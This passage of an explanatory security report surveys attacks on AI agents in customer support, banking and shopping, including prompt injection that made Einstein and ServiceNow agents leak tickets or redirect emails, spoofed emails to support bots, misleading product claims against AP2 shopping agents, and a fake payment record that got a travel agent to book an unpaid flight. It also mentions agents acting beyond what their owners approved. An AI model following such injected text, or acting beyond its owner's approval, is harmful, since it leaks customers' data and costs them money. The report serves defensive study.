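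Restricting where an agent can send email also fails if the agent can rewrite the list of addresses. In another demonstration in *Pwn the Enterprise*, the attacker submitted a support case through a web form. When a sales representative asked Einstein, Salesforce's assistant, about open cases, it replaced the email addresses of all the customer contacts with one the attacker had chosen. The company's ordinary emails to customers would then go through the attacker's server, without the agent having to send anything. Only companies that had enabled an optional action were vulnerable. Salesforce told Zenity it was already working on a fix but would not say when it would be ready.

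### Agents that enlist other agents

In the replica, the agent that read the attacker's email also had the tools to carry out the instructions in it. A company can split those jobs between separate agents, as TrendAI recommended after its test with the encrypted email addresses. This helps only if the agent that reads strangers' text can't pass their instructions to the agent that has the tools.

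ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support requests. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes many agents with narrow jobs, and an agent that can't finish a task can get help from another. According to AppOmni, a coordinating program finds a suitable agent on the same team. By default, ServiceNow puts agents that share a chat channel on one team and makes them available to each other, often without the customer realising.

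Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents in a channel that only administrators could use. One read and categorized support tickets. The other could read, create and change tickets and similar records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not open anyone else's.

As that user, he filed a ticket and wrote in its description that the agent had to copy the text of another ticket into this one before it could do its job, and that other agents could help. An administrator then asked the first agent to categorise the ticket. The agent enlisted the second one, which fetched the private ticket and copied its text into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read it.

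The data leaked the same way as in the Supabase demonstration, through a ticket the attacker was allowed to open. But the agent that first read the attacker's text had a harmless job, so a company reviewing that agent alone might have considered it safe. What an attacker can achieve depends on the tools of every agent on the team. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user administrator rights and, where outgoing email was set up, to send data out.

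Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation. This protects against a dishonest employee, but much less when an administrator asks about a stranger's ticket, because the agents can then act on the stranger's text with the administrator's permissions. If a support worker with access to only a few tickets had asked the same question, the agents could have leaked only those tickets.

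ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout AppOmni's tests. Amazon's built-in filter did better in tests on the Bedrock platform by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 passed malicious instructions between the agents in a demonstration application, and the filter stopped all of those attacks once the researchers turned it on. But the result covers only the attacks Unit 42 had written, and customers have to know to turn the filter on.

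### ServiceNow's "as designed"

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain it more clearly. It also emailed customers about the risks but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Costello thinks customers should have to turn it on themselves.

He agrees that there was no bug to fix, calling the result "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025). The administrator was allowed to read both tickets, so the software broke none of its access rules. By contrast, ServiceNow quickly fixed BodySnatcher, another flaw that AppOmni found, which let an attacker who knew an account holder's email address impersonate them.

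ServiceNow describes the permissions accurately but says little about whether the defaults are sensible. Customers can define who may use an agent and which data it may access, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue kept at MIT. But AppOmni says that most users, and even administrators, don't know that the coordinating components exist, and customers are unlikely to restrict components they don't know about.

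AppOmni advises customers to separate agents into teams by task, and to require a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends email. It says the attack works only when the tools run without supervision. Costello told AdExchanger that human approval was "the only way to fix this", which goes further than his article. A tool that could change only a ticket's category would also have prevented the leak, without anyone approving each change.

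AppOmni also recommends monitoring, which it sells. On 19 November, in the same month that The Hacker News covered the research, AppOmni (2025) announced a product that blocks such attacks on ServiceNow's agents. The AI Agent Index classes the finding as "risk research, not an incident report". That is fair because the test used only accounts that Costello controlled.

### Whose email and whose account

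BodySnatcher worked because a system accepted an email address as proof of identity. A support agent that works by email may have little other evidence of who is writing. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that De Ceukelaire's research on such weaknesses earned over $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends. The article, based on his talk at the DEF CON 34 security conference, doesn't name the companies that paid or describe how they fixed the flaws. It mixes cases from live systems with illustrative examples. De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes.

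An email can name its sender in more than one place, just as a letter can have one name on the envelope and another at the top of the page. Mail servers use the envelope sender to deliver the message, while the recipient normally sees the other one. Mail systems check whether a message comes from the domain it names, which is the part of an address after the @ sign. But an attacker can send a message that passes this check for a domain they own and still displays someone else's address.

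Suppose a stranger sends Fernhill such an email with Maya's address on display. Each part of the system may then associate the request with somebody different:

| Part of the system | What it relies on | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Mail system | The domain that passed the check | The stranger, who owns the domain |
| Agent | The address displayed in the message | Maya |
| Account database | The login that came with the tool call | Fernhill's agent, which may read every order |

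The mail system and the database correctly verify the attacker's domain and the agent's login, respectively, but no program checks whether the verified sender owns the account before the agent opens it. The agent may then reply to an address the attacker supplied. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report that in some instances the attacker could receive a copy of an answer containing the victim's data.

A company can close part of this gap by rejecting emails whose verified domain doesn't match the displayed address. But even a properly verified email from Maya's mailbox doesn't prove that she asked for anything, because mailboxes also send automatic replies that their owners never see. That hardly matters for a general question about lamps, but Fernhill needs better proof for a request for a refund or a new delivery address.

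In another case, the attacker used their own address and still received another customer's profile. The agent copied the address into its request exactly as the attacker typed it. Mail software ignored part of the address, but the account system treated that part as the other customer's address. A conventional shop could make the same mistake, and either could fix it by converting the address to a standard form and passing it on strictly as a value. Lilli's developers made a related mistake with field names.

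Extra identity checks can also fail. One agent required a code from the customer's email before it would change a phone number, and it limited the number of guesses. But it counted guesses separately for each spelling of the same address, so the attacker got three more by changing the spelling. Automated phone lines may not carry over the count of earlier attempts when the caller rings again. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe taking over an account by guessing the last four digits of a US Social Security number, which have only 10,000 possible values. The limit should apply to the account, across all spellings and channels.

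All of these failures come from letting the customer's message determine the account. On Fernhill's website, Maya's session determines the account, and nothing she types can change it. For email, the shop could send a sign-in link to the address stored with her order and open the account only after she has used it. A stranger who wrote in Maya's name would gain nothing, although Maya would get a link she hadn't asked for. Customers would also wait longer for an answer.

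### Phishing from the company's own address

An attacker can also use a support agent to reach customers without stealing any data. Many chat services, with or without a language model, can email the customer a transcript of the conversation. If the attacker can choose both the text and the recipient, the company sends the attacker's message under its own name. The attacker can use such emails for phishing, which means posing as someone the victim trusts to obtain passwords or money.

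Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say most security teams consider transcripts a minor problem. In one case, though, the chatbot also let customers continue the conversation by email and didn't check who had sent each message. The attacker wrote to it in the victim's name, and the chatbot sent the victim a phishing email from the company's support address. The usual advice to check the sender's address would not have helped, because the address was genuine.

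In a conventional shop, an order confirmation follows a template, so a customer can change only a few details. An agent can write a new message for each request, which is partly why companies want one. Fernhill could still have the email tool remove links to other websites and send transcripts only to customers who have signed in. An employee could read each message before it goes out, but De Ceukelaire found that attackers can also mislead the people who approve an agent's work.

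The support inbox can also expose the company's own accounts. If Fernhill registered its social media account with its support address, login codes for that account arrive in the same inbox as Maya's complaint. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how an agent could remember an instruction from an attacker's email and send the attacker a code that arrives later. They use the social network X as an example but don't claim to have taken over an account there. The simplest protection is to send these codes to a mailbox that the agent can't read.

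The AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser also disclosed a code. The victim received an email with hidden instructions and asked the assistant to write a reply, and a copy of the reply containing the code went to the attacker. Chrome's vulnerability programme marked the report of this attack "Won't Fix".

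## Payment by a buyer's agent: the Agent Payments Protocol

The Chrome assistant that disclosed a login code worked for the person who received the email, not for a company. Customers now also use agents to shop, pay bills and manage savings. In October 2026, US banks said they had found such agents operating inside customer accounts.

Most of the agents had got into accounts with the customer's help. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Madison Mills of Axios, which broke the story, explains that in many cases people had given an agent their username and password. She also found signs of agents doing things their owners hadn't approved, such as phoning the bank with a complaint. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, called most of the activity "in no way cyberattacks". Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports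 that neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money.

A bank that receives the right password has little way of knowing who or what typed it. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), an agent that logs in this way gets all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record of its actions. Mother Jones reports that a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell an agent acting for a customer from one that has gone rogue. Tom's assistant at Fernhill caused a similar problem when it issued refunds under his name, but the shop, unlike the banks, had chosen the assistant.

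JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup don't allow outside agents to log in as a customer. Their customers can still share read-only information, such as balances, through open banking providers, which connect apps to bank accounts. Morgan Stanley also blocks agents, though it says it has seen no rogue ones. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week and is developing a read-only connection that will use MCP. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that Schwab's own permissions will make the connection read-only, since MCP doesn't.

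Bank of America is limiting agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). Wells Fargo does not block agents outright. From 24 November, its customers may use them at their own risk, and its terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's terms from January apply the same rule to customers who give an agent access.

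Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The average US current account pays 0.1 per cent interest, but an agent could move idle money to one that pays over 3 per cent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3 per cent on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, The Paypers reports. Solving the security problem therefore might not be enough to persuade the banks to let agents move money.

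### A signed permission instead of a password

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one proposal for letting an agent pay without giving it a password. The customer approves a signed statement of what the agent may buy, and the shop and payment companies check it before taking money. Google released version 0.1 in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026.

AP2 covers purchases, so it wouldn't help a bank deal with an agent that moves savings between accounts. According to AP2's documentation, the first version supports cards and similar methods, and the developers plan to add real-time bank transfers.

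The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. If Maya's own agent bought a lamp from Fernhill, they might look like this:

| Role | In Maya's purchase | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The agent Maya uses | Finds products, assembles the basket and carries out the purchase |
| Merchant | Fernhill Lamps | Signs the basket and checks that the agent may buy it |
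| Credential provider | Maya's digital wallet | Checks that the agent may pay and releases a payment credential |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that handles Fernhill's card payments | Checks that the credential is for this purchase and processes the payment |
| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen on Maya's phone | Shows Maya what she is approving and obtains her consent |

One company can take on several roles. A language model may handle communication for any role except the trusted surface, but ordinary program code must do all the checking. The specification treats every agent as a potential attacker.

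The customer gives permission through mandates, which are signed records of the purchase or payment she has authorised. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Each mandate can be closed, covering one finished basket, or open, setting limits for a basket the agent will put together later.

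### A purchase with Maya present

Suppose Maya asks her agent for a second lamp like her first. The agent finds it at Fernhill for £38 and adds it to a basket. Fernhill's software digitally signs a record of the basket and sends it to the agent. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed a text and whether the text has changed since.

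The agent gets a list of Maya's cards from her wallet, picks one, drafts two closed mandates and passes them to the confirmation screen. Maya sees the lamp and the price and approves. Her phone can then sign the mandates with her key, or the company behind the agent can sign them with its key if the shop and the wallet trust that company to have asked for her approval.

The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token. The agent then sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to Fernhill. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed, and its processor takes the payment. The agent receives a signed receipt for the basket and another for the payment.

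A hash ties the payment to the basket. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and changing a single character of the text produces a different string. If C is the basket record that Fernhill signed and H is the hash function, the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate contain the same value under different names:

`checkout_hash = H(C) = transaction_id`

If someone changes the price in C from £38 to £380, C's hash no longer matches the one in the mandates, and Fernhill must reject the purchase. For the same reason, nobody can use the Payment Mandate for the lamp to pay for a different basket. AP2 requires a type of signature with a random element, so that two identical baskets have different hashes. This makes it harder to work out what Maya bought from the hash alone.

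According to the specification, an ordinary checkout page can often do the same job when the customer approves the finished basket. The mandates are more useful when she isn't present at checkout.

### A purchase while Maya is away

Suppose Maya wants the lamp only if its price drops below £35, which might happen overnight. Before bed, she approves an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate on her phone. The mandates state her limits, such as the product, the highest price and the shops the agent may use. They also contain the agent's public key, so a different agent can't use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.

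When the price drops, Fernhill signs the basket as before. The agent drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own secret key, so Maya doesn't see the final basket before the agent pays. Fernhill receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates, and the wallet receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. Each checks that the closed mandate was signed with the key named in the open one and that the purchase is within Maya's limits.

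A bank would learn much more from this than from a shared password, because the agent has its own key and the limits are on record. But if someone misleads the agent, it still signs with the same key.

### A £55 lamp within a £60 limit

Larkhall Lighting, another invented shop, sells two reading lamps, one for £38 and one for £55. Maya approves open mandates that let her agent spend up to £60 on one reading lamp from Larkhall. She tells the agent she wants the cheapest one, but the mandates record only the limits.

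Larkhall's description of the £55 lamp claims that it replaces the £38 model, which is no longer available. In fact, the cheaper lamp is in stock. The agent relies on the description and buys the £55 lamp, and every check succeeds:

| Check | What Maya approved | What the agent bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | One reading lamp | One reading lamp | Pass |
| Shop | Larkhall | Larkhall | Pass |
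| Price | At most £60 | £55 | Pass |
| Signature | The agent's key | The agent's key | Pass |
| Hash | Must match the basket Larkhall signed | Matches | Pass |

Maya pays £17, or about 45 per cent, more than she needed to. No check compares £55 with £38, because the cheaper lamp is not in the basket or the mandates. A limit of £40 would have blocked the purchase, but if the cheaper lamp really had been unavailable, Maya would have had no lamp.

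If nobody has stolen a key, the signatures still prove that Larkhall offered the lamp at £55 and that Maya allowed up to £60. Neither can alter the record afterwards. AP2's stated principle is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", but the mandates can verify only the part of Maya's intent that she turned into limits.

That may matter if Maya asks for her money back. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves dispute resolution to others. Larkhall could produce a valid set of signatures, while she would need a copy of the false description.

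### How often a product description misleads the agent

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested this weakness in version 0.1. They built a shopping agent and the other agents it needed on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and ran 30 trials with the same request for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten, one product's description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first. The agent did so every time, and in six cases the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In ten trials without the instruction, the agent never put an irrelevant product first.

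In the remaining ten trials, the user was the attacker and tried to obtain other customers' data. The agent disclosed some of that data in two trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 6 to 51 per cent. The ranking result is clearer, but it measures the agent's recommendations, not purchases. The user would still have had to approve the basket.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran much larger tests with fictional customers on Google's sample code for version 0.2. They use the version 0.1 names for the mandates (intent, cart and payment). The attacker was a merchant that could write anything in its product descriptions but had no access to the customer's wallet or keys.

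| Attack | What the merchant's text does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to fetch another customer's payment details | 90 per cent of 50 trials |
| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to alter the basket, for example by adding a product or raising a price | 56 per cent of 50 trials |
| Selection Whisper | Makes a factual claim that favours a dearer product | 73.3 per cent of 90 trials |

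The researchers had improved the wording of the first two attacks over several rounds. In the first round, Vault Whisper succeeded in only 32 per cent of attempts and Branded Whisper in 14 per cent. All three rates in the table come from small, cheap Gemini Flash-Lite models. Selection Whisper succeeded in only 23.3 per cent of trials against the Flash-Lite model that the sample code uses by default. The higher rate in the table is for that model's successor.

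Selection Whisper is the trick Larkhall used, and it's hard to train a model to resist because the text contains no instruction. A claim about stock looks like the information a shopping agent needs. Across 17 Google models, the attack succeeded in 23.3 to 73.3 per cent of trials, and the more capable Gemini Pro models were among the most vulnerable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted the claim in 41.1 per cent of trials, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepted it in 1.2 per cent. Claude often suggested checking the claim with the merchant or proposed another product.

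A model can therefore learn to question such claims. But AP2 is meant to work with agents from many companies, and Google can't choose their models. Louck and colleagues found no pattern by price or vendor that would help a buyer pick a resistant model.

They also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the merchant's claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never recommended that product in 12 trials with a page that lacked the claim. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the assistant was better protected against claims entered in the chat than against claims it read online.

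The success rates for Selection Whisper again count recommendations. In the sample set-up, the customer still had to confirm the basket, but nothing in it showed that a cheaper product was available. The researchers have not yet fully tested this attack on the sample agent that buys while the customer is away, where it could do the most harm.

### The binding defence

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, whose main part uses ordinary code to check whether each step towards payment matches what the customer approved and what the merchant displayed. A-VIP also includes a filter for malicious text, but two other language models rewrote 79 per cent of the Branded Whisper instructions so that they got past it.

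Vault Whisper works because the sample agent can ask the wallet for payment methods using anyone's email address. The request comes before there is a basket, so no mandate can prevent it. With A-VIP, the agent supplies only an identifier for the current session, and the wallet finds the account from the customer's login. The agent gets back a single-use token tied to one basket and one merchant. A simpler check that the account belongs to the session would also stop the leak, as the researchers acknowledge. Fernhill's order look-up needed the same check. The vendor has accepted the leak as a bug of moderate severity and is working on a fix.

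A-VIP counters Branded Whisper by comparing the basket with a record of the products and prices that the merchant displayed. It rejects a product that wasn't on display, a changed price, or a payment to someone other than the merchant that displayed the product. In the tests, it caught all seven kinds of altered basket and blocked no legitimate ones. The check depends on the shopping agent keeping an accurate record. Developers would have to use ordinary code to keep that record, because a misled model might get it wrong too.

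AP2's own limits can block some of these attacks. The sample agent for customers who are present sets no limits, but the one for absent customers sets a maximum amount and a list of permitted payees. The researchers applied these limits to the results of attacks on 27 models. The list of payees blocked all 634 redirected payments. A maximum equal to the displayed price blocked all 534 inflated charges, such as $401.35 for a $349 product. But the limits allowed all 597 baskets with an unrequested extra, because the total hadn't changed.

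None of these checks stops Selection Whisper, since the basket contains a real product at its displayed price. A-VIP blocked none of the 68 baskets the attack influenced, but it sent them all to the customer for confirmation because each contained a product that cost more than the cheapest one matching the request.

This rule also interrupts legitimate purchases. The researchers tested it on 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. A-VIP asked for confirmation for all 16 requests without a budget and none of the 8 with one, because it treats a budget as approval to spend up to that amount. The researchers conclude that stating a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. That seems too optimistic, because Maya's £60 limit is a budget, so her agent could buy the £55 lamp without asking. If A-VIP did ask, the purchase would have to wait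 until she woke up.

### Attacks on the systems around the mandates

A merchant can also influence the limits themselves. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a customer who tells an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50. The agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which compares the proposed mandates with the customer's request. A software update has changed the comparing agent's instructions so that it accepts differences that seem justified.

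The merchant states in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. Its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copies the range into the open Payment Mandate without restricting who receives the money. The extra $30 appears on the confirmation screen as headroom, and the customer approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. The payment is valid because it is within the signed limit, although the customer had said $50.

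This attack requires a faulty update, a dishonest merchant and a customer who doesn't question the $80. A fixed rule in code could prevent it by rejecting any maximum above the amount the customer stated. The researchers also want the screen to show the exact maximum and warn when the payee is unrestricted.

The camera is one of five demonstrations in a wider study of version 0.2. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats and score each one for the kinds of system it could affect, such as a single shopping agent or a marketplace. Eight were rated High, with a score of at least 7.0 out of 10, in at least one kind of system. Each score averages a conventional measure of severity with a measure of how much the use of an agent adds to the risk. The researchers multiply the result by 0.97 because they had demonstrations, not attacks seen in real use. For misleading product data, the sum is:

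`(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2`

The method gives higher scores to threats that depend on an agent's behaviour. Reusing an old mandate has a higher conventional score of 8.9, but with a single agent it scores only 4.0 on the second measure, for a total of 6.3. Eight other raters applied the method to a sample of the threats and reached the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. That suggests the scoring is consistent, but the scores don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

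In another demonstration, a fraudster with a stolen card number runs their own shopping agent. Google's sample code lets the agent attach information about the risk of fraud to a payment, without checking where that information came from. The fraudster's agent reports a low risk and claims that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check, so the payment companies skip that check. They should accept such information only if a source they trust has signed it.

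Two more demonstrations are confused deputy attacks on the credential provider, carried out on platforms that many businesses share. In one, the credential provider stores payment tokens without recording which shop each belongs to, so one shop can retrieve the tokens of a rival's customers. In the other, a competitor gives its tool almost the same name as the real pricing tool, so some of the agent's requests go to the competitor. It then uses the transaction details in those requests to make the credential provider act on its behalf.

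### Replay and what version 0.2 fixed

An attacker who obtains a valid payment authorisation may try to use it again, which is called a replay. According to Aviv and colleagues, earlier researchers found that someone could reuse a version 0.1 mandate, or attach it to a different transaction, without detection. Version 0.2 added defences against both. A closed mandate is valid for one purchase, and the companies that check it must reject a second use. Version 0.2 also introduced purchases made while the customer is absent, and the rules that tie an open mandate to one agent's key.

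An open mandate doesn't name a particular basket, so an agent with Maya's £60 permission for one lamp could try to use it at five shops and spend up to £300. AP2 prohibits an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. It is odd to rely on the agent to obey this rule, since the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. One shop can't see what the agent buys at another, so Maya's wallet can better enforce the rule, if it tracks what each mandate has paid for.

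The new defences also work only if both sides use the new version. In the last of the five demonstrations, the attacker answers the agent's search for a merchant with an address that differs from the real one by one character. The agent accepts the near match and connects to a server that supports only version 0.1. All the signatures are still valid, but the transaction is no longer protected against replay. The agent should require an exact match and cancel the purchase if it doesn't find one.

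### The protocol's current status

Aviv and colleagues ran their demonstrations on a system they had built because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2. Google's public code covers only part of the protocol. The studies therefore show what can go wrong in sample code and test systems, and a finished commercial service may have checks that these lack. The studies also don't show whether a card network or bank would have stopped the payments afterwards.

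AP2 is still under development. Google keeps the latest version in a public code repository, while working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, are turning it into a standard, according to AP2's website. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a separate standard for how agents and shops exchange product and basket information, includes AP2 as an optional extension. The extension applies only when both the business and the buyer's platform support it, according to UCP's *ap2 mandates*. Inclusion in UCP makes AP2 easier to adopt but doesn't show that any shop has adopted it.

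Meta, whose Muse assistant prompted many of the October restrictions, may also help banks. National Law Review reports that it is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. That could help a bank distinguish customers' agents from impostors, but the bank would still have to decide how much money an agent may move when its request could stem from a merchant's false claim.

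## Selling and marketplace agents: bookings, gift cards and redirected payments

When a shopping agent accepts a false claim, its own customer usually bears the loss, but a seller's agent that makes the same error can wrongly issue a refund or give away a plane seat at the seller's expense. In a marketplace where agents hire other companies' services, a dishonest description can also change who gets paid.

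### A flight without a payment

Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes an attack on Varda, a travel agent he invented as an example. He works for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications. Varda has tools for searching and booking flights, taking payments and sending email. After the customer chooses a flight, Varda charges the card, and the payment tool returns a record with a transaction number. Varda then passes that number to the booking tool.

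Varda's system prompt prohibits it from confirming a booking without a successful payment on record. The attacker learns this rule by asking Varda what has to happen before a booking, and learns what a payment record looks like by making a genuine purchase.

The attacker then finds a $602.24 flight and types a fake payment record for that amount into the chat, followed by a fake reply in which Varda accepts it. When the attacker asks for the ticket, the model treats the fake text as part of the earlier conversation and calls the booking tool with the invented transaction number.

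| Step | What should happen | What happens in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Varda finds a flight and its price | The same |
| Pay | The payment tool charges the card and returns a transaction number | The attacker types a false record with an invented number |
| Verify | The booking service looks up the payment | The booking service assumes that Varda has checked |
| Book | The booking service issues a ticket for a paid flight | The booking service issues a ticket for an unpaid flight |

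Amit gives no success rate and doesn't say which model Varda uses. His claim that a model can't distinguish its own earlier output from an attacker's text is too strong, since Ye and colleagues found that the degree of confusion varies. But Varda's booking service would accept any invented number it received.

### What the booking service has to check

Amit recommends that the booking service itself look up the transaction in the payments database. The invented number isn't there, so the service would refuse the booking even if the model concluded that the customer had paid.

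The service should check that the payment was for this customer, offer and amount, and that nobody has refunded it or used it for another booking. If the service checks only that the number exists, the attacker could reuse the real one from the earlier purchase, which cost $487.50 in Amit's example, for the $602.24 flight.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, test for this kind of gap mathematically. They built models of four protocols, including AP2, and used a program called Tamarin to search for sequences of steps that break a stated rule. Many of their rules require every effect to have a matching earlier condition. For Varda, such a rule might be:

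`Booked(customer, offer, amount) at time i ⇒ Paid(customer, offer, amount) at some time j < i`

Varda breaks this rule because its booking service accepts a number that matches no payment. Jiang and colleagues report 40 previously undocumented flaws in the four protocols. In many of them, each step is valid but the steps don't fit together. They confirmed ten representative flaws with working demonstrations or other checks against the protocols' code and data formats. A flaw in a model reveals a missing rule but doesn't show that anyone could steal money from a finished service.

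One of the four, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, ties a payment token to a particular amount, currency, merchant and checkout session. If Varda's payments worked this way and the booking service enforced those limits, the attacker couldn't use the earlier payment for another flight.

In AP2's sample code, the shop checks that a token is unused, takes the payment and then marks the token as used. Two copies of the program can therefore accept the same token if they check it at nearly the same moment. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reproduced this flaw. Both copies accepted the token in 30 per cent of trials when the gap between checking and marking was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57 per cent when it was 2 milliseconds. When the copies started together, both accepted it every time. A database can prevent this by checking and marking the token in one indivisible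 operation. The same method stops customers from using a voucher twice in a conventional shop.

### A trip for $0

A customer may also try to change the price. Some conventional shops have included the price in the order form and accepted whatever the browser sent back, so a customer could edit the price before paying. A shop prevents this by looking up the price in its own catalogue.

Tenable achieved the same result with the Copilot Studio test agent that had leaked card details. The agent could edit reservations so that customers could change dates or guest numbers. Its permission also covered the price field, and a prompt injection made it change the price from $1,000 to $0. The bookings and customers were fictional. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's changes to particular fields. An editing tool that accepted only dates and guest numbers would have prevented the price change.

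The conventional check works just as well when an agent places the order. Amazon tells merchants who sell through its Alexa+ assistant that their own systems determine prices, tax and stock, and that the product details it sends are only a hint. So the assistant might order the wrong lamp from Fernhill, but it couldn't set the price.

There is less evidence from live shops. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports claims by Rein Security about a major retailer's assistant. Rein says that a filter limited the chat to shopping topics but didn't cover the search box. It also says its researchers got the assistant to read a web page they controlled and eventually ran their own code in the system behind the assistant.

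Rein reported the flaws on 13 March 2026 and says the retailer had not fixed them by 16 July. Rein withholds the retailer's name for legal reasons, so outsiders can't check its claims. It says it changed no production systems, and it doesn't claim to have obtained any goods or refunds.

### Gift cards and returns under the Universal Commerce Protocol

Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes two ways criminals might exploit agents that use the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google introduced in January 2026. Unit 42 wrote the scenarios with help from language models and demonstrated neither.

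In the gift-card scenario, a shopping agent looks for discounts on a website that the attacker runs. The agent follows instructions hidden in the site's text and adds a $100 gift card for the attacker to the basket. The customer sees only the total, assumes the extra is tax or fees, and approves. They later ask their bank to reverse the charge, which leaves the retailer with the loss and an unhappy customer.

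This attack works only if the confirmation screen hides what is in the basket. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* requires the customer to complete the purchase by hand in a trusted interface, unless the system supports AP2 mandates. The customer could notice the gift card on an itemised screen, and a price limit in an AP2 mandate could block the extra $100. The retailer could also hold a gift card sent to an unfamiliar email address until the customer confirms it, as it could for an order placed by a person.

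In the returns scenario, the attacker lists a cheap product on a marketplace and hides instructions in its page. A buyer's agent reads the page to find out how to return the product. The hidden instructions are to skip the return check and trigger an instant refund with a made-up tracking number. Since the attacker is also the seller, the attacker profits only if someone else, such as the marketplace, funds the refund.

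Universal Commerce Protocol's *Order Capability* doesn't include the refund command in this scenario. The August 2026 version gives agents one operation, looking up an order. It names a permission for cancellations and returns but defines no command for either, and the business records any refund itself. Shopify's *Order MCP* describes a tool that can also only read orders, and refunds start on the merchant's own order page.

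The attack would therefore need a shop that had added its own refund tool and accepted, without checking, the agent's report that the parcel was on its way. Unit 42 warns that criminals could submit 10,000 false returns in an hour and drain a retailer's cash. If the shop waited for its warehouse to scan each parcel before paying, it would issue no refunds for those false returns.

Fraudsters already use AI-generated evidence to claim refunds, and this doesn't require prompt injection. The Paypers' *AI, agentic commerce and the future of fraud teams* cites a survey by Ravelin, which sells fraud detection, in which two-thirds of merchants had seen such evidence.

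*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) reports that merchants respond by asking for more photos and videos, because a fraudster may struggle to fake several consistent views of the same damage. They also offer an exchange or ask for the product back, which fraudsters typically refuse because they want the money. Fernhill's agent could make the same requests. However, better image and video generators could make the extra photos less useful, and posting back a £38 lamp may cost the shop more than the broken lamp is worth.

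### Three platforms and 33 vulnerabilities

The race between two copies of a program was one finding in Louck's July 2026 study of software that lets agents find and pay for services. The study covers CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and connects them to a marketplace; Fetch.ai's uAgents, a toolkit for building agents that find each other through a central directory; and the AP2 sample code.

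Louck reports 33 "structural" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker can exploit whichever model the agent uses. One of the 33 is an attack that combines three of the others. The remaining 32 have five causes:

| Cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting data from a marketplace or directory without checking its source | 3 | A false directory entry sends an agent's messages to the attacker |
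| Taking an identity or payment destination from an untrusted source | 3 | CoralOS pays whichever account a remote server names |
| Exposing passwords or keys | 4 | CoralOS writes agents' secret keys to its log |
| Checking something and acting on it in separate steps | 9 | One AP2 payment token pays for two purchases |
| Not enforcing what a caller may do | 13 | An agent with a valid mandate gets a payment credential meant for the payment processor |

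Louck rightly says that these are familiar mistakes in conventional web software and that developers can fix them without improving any model. The study's claim of a 100 per cent success rate "wherever live-measured" needs some care, because it tested only one of the 14 AP2 findings on a running system and established the other 13 from the code. Some of the attacks also work only if the attacker already controls a marketplace or can divert its internet traffic.

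One of the Fetch.ai flaws can cause losses without an attacker. The software creates two wallet keys, uses one and saves the other, so after a restart nobody can recover money sent to the wallet it had been using.

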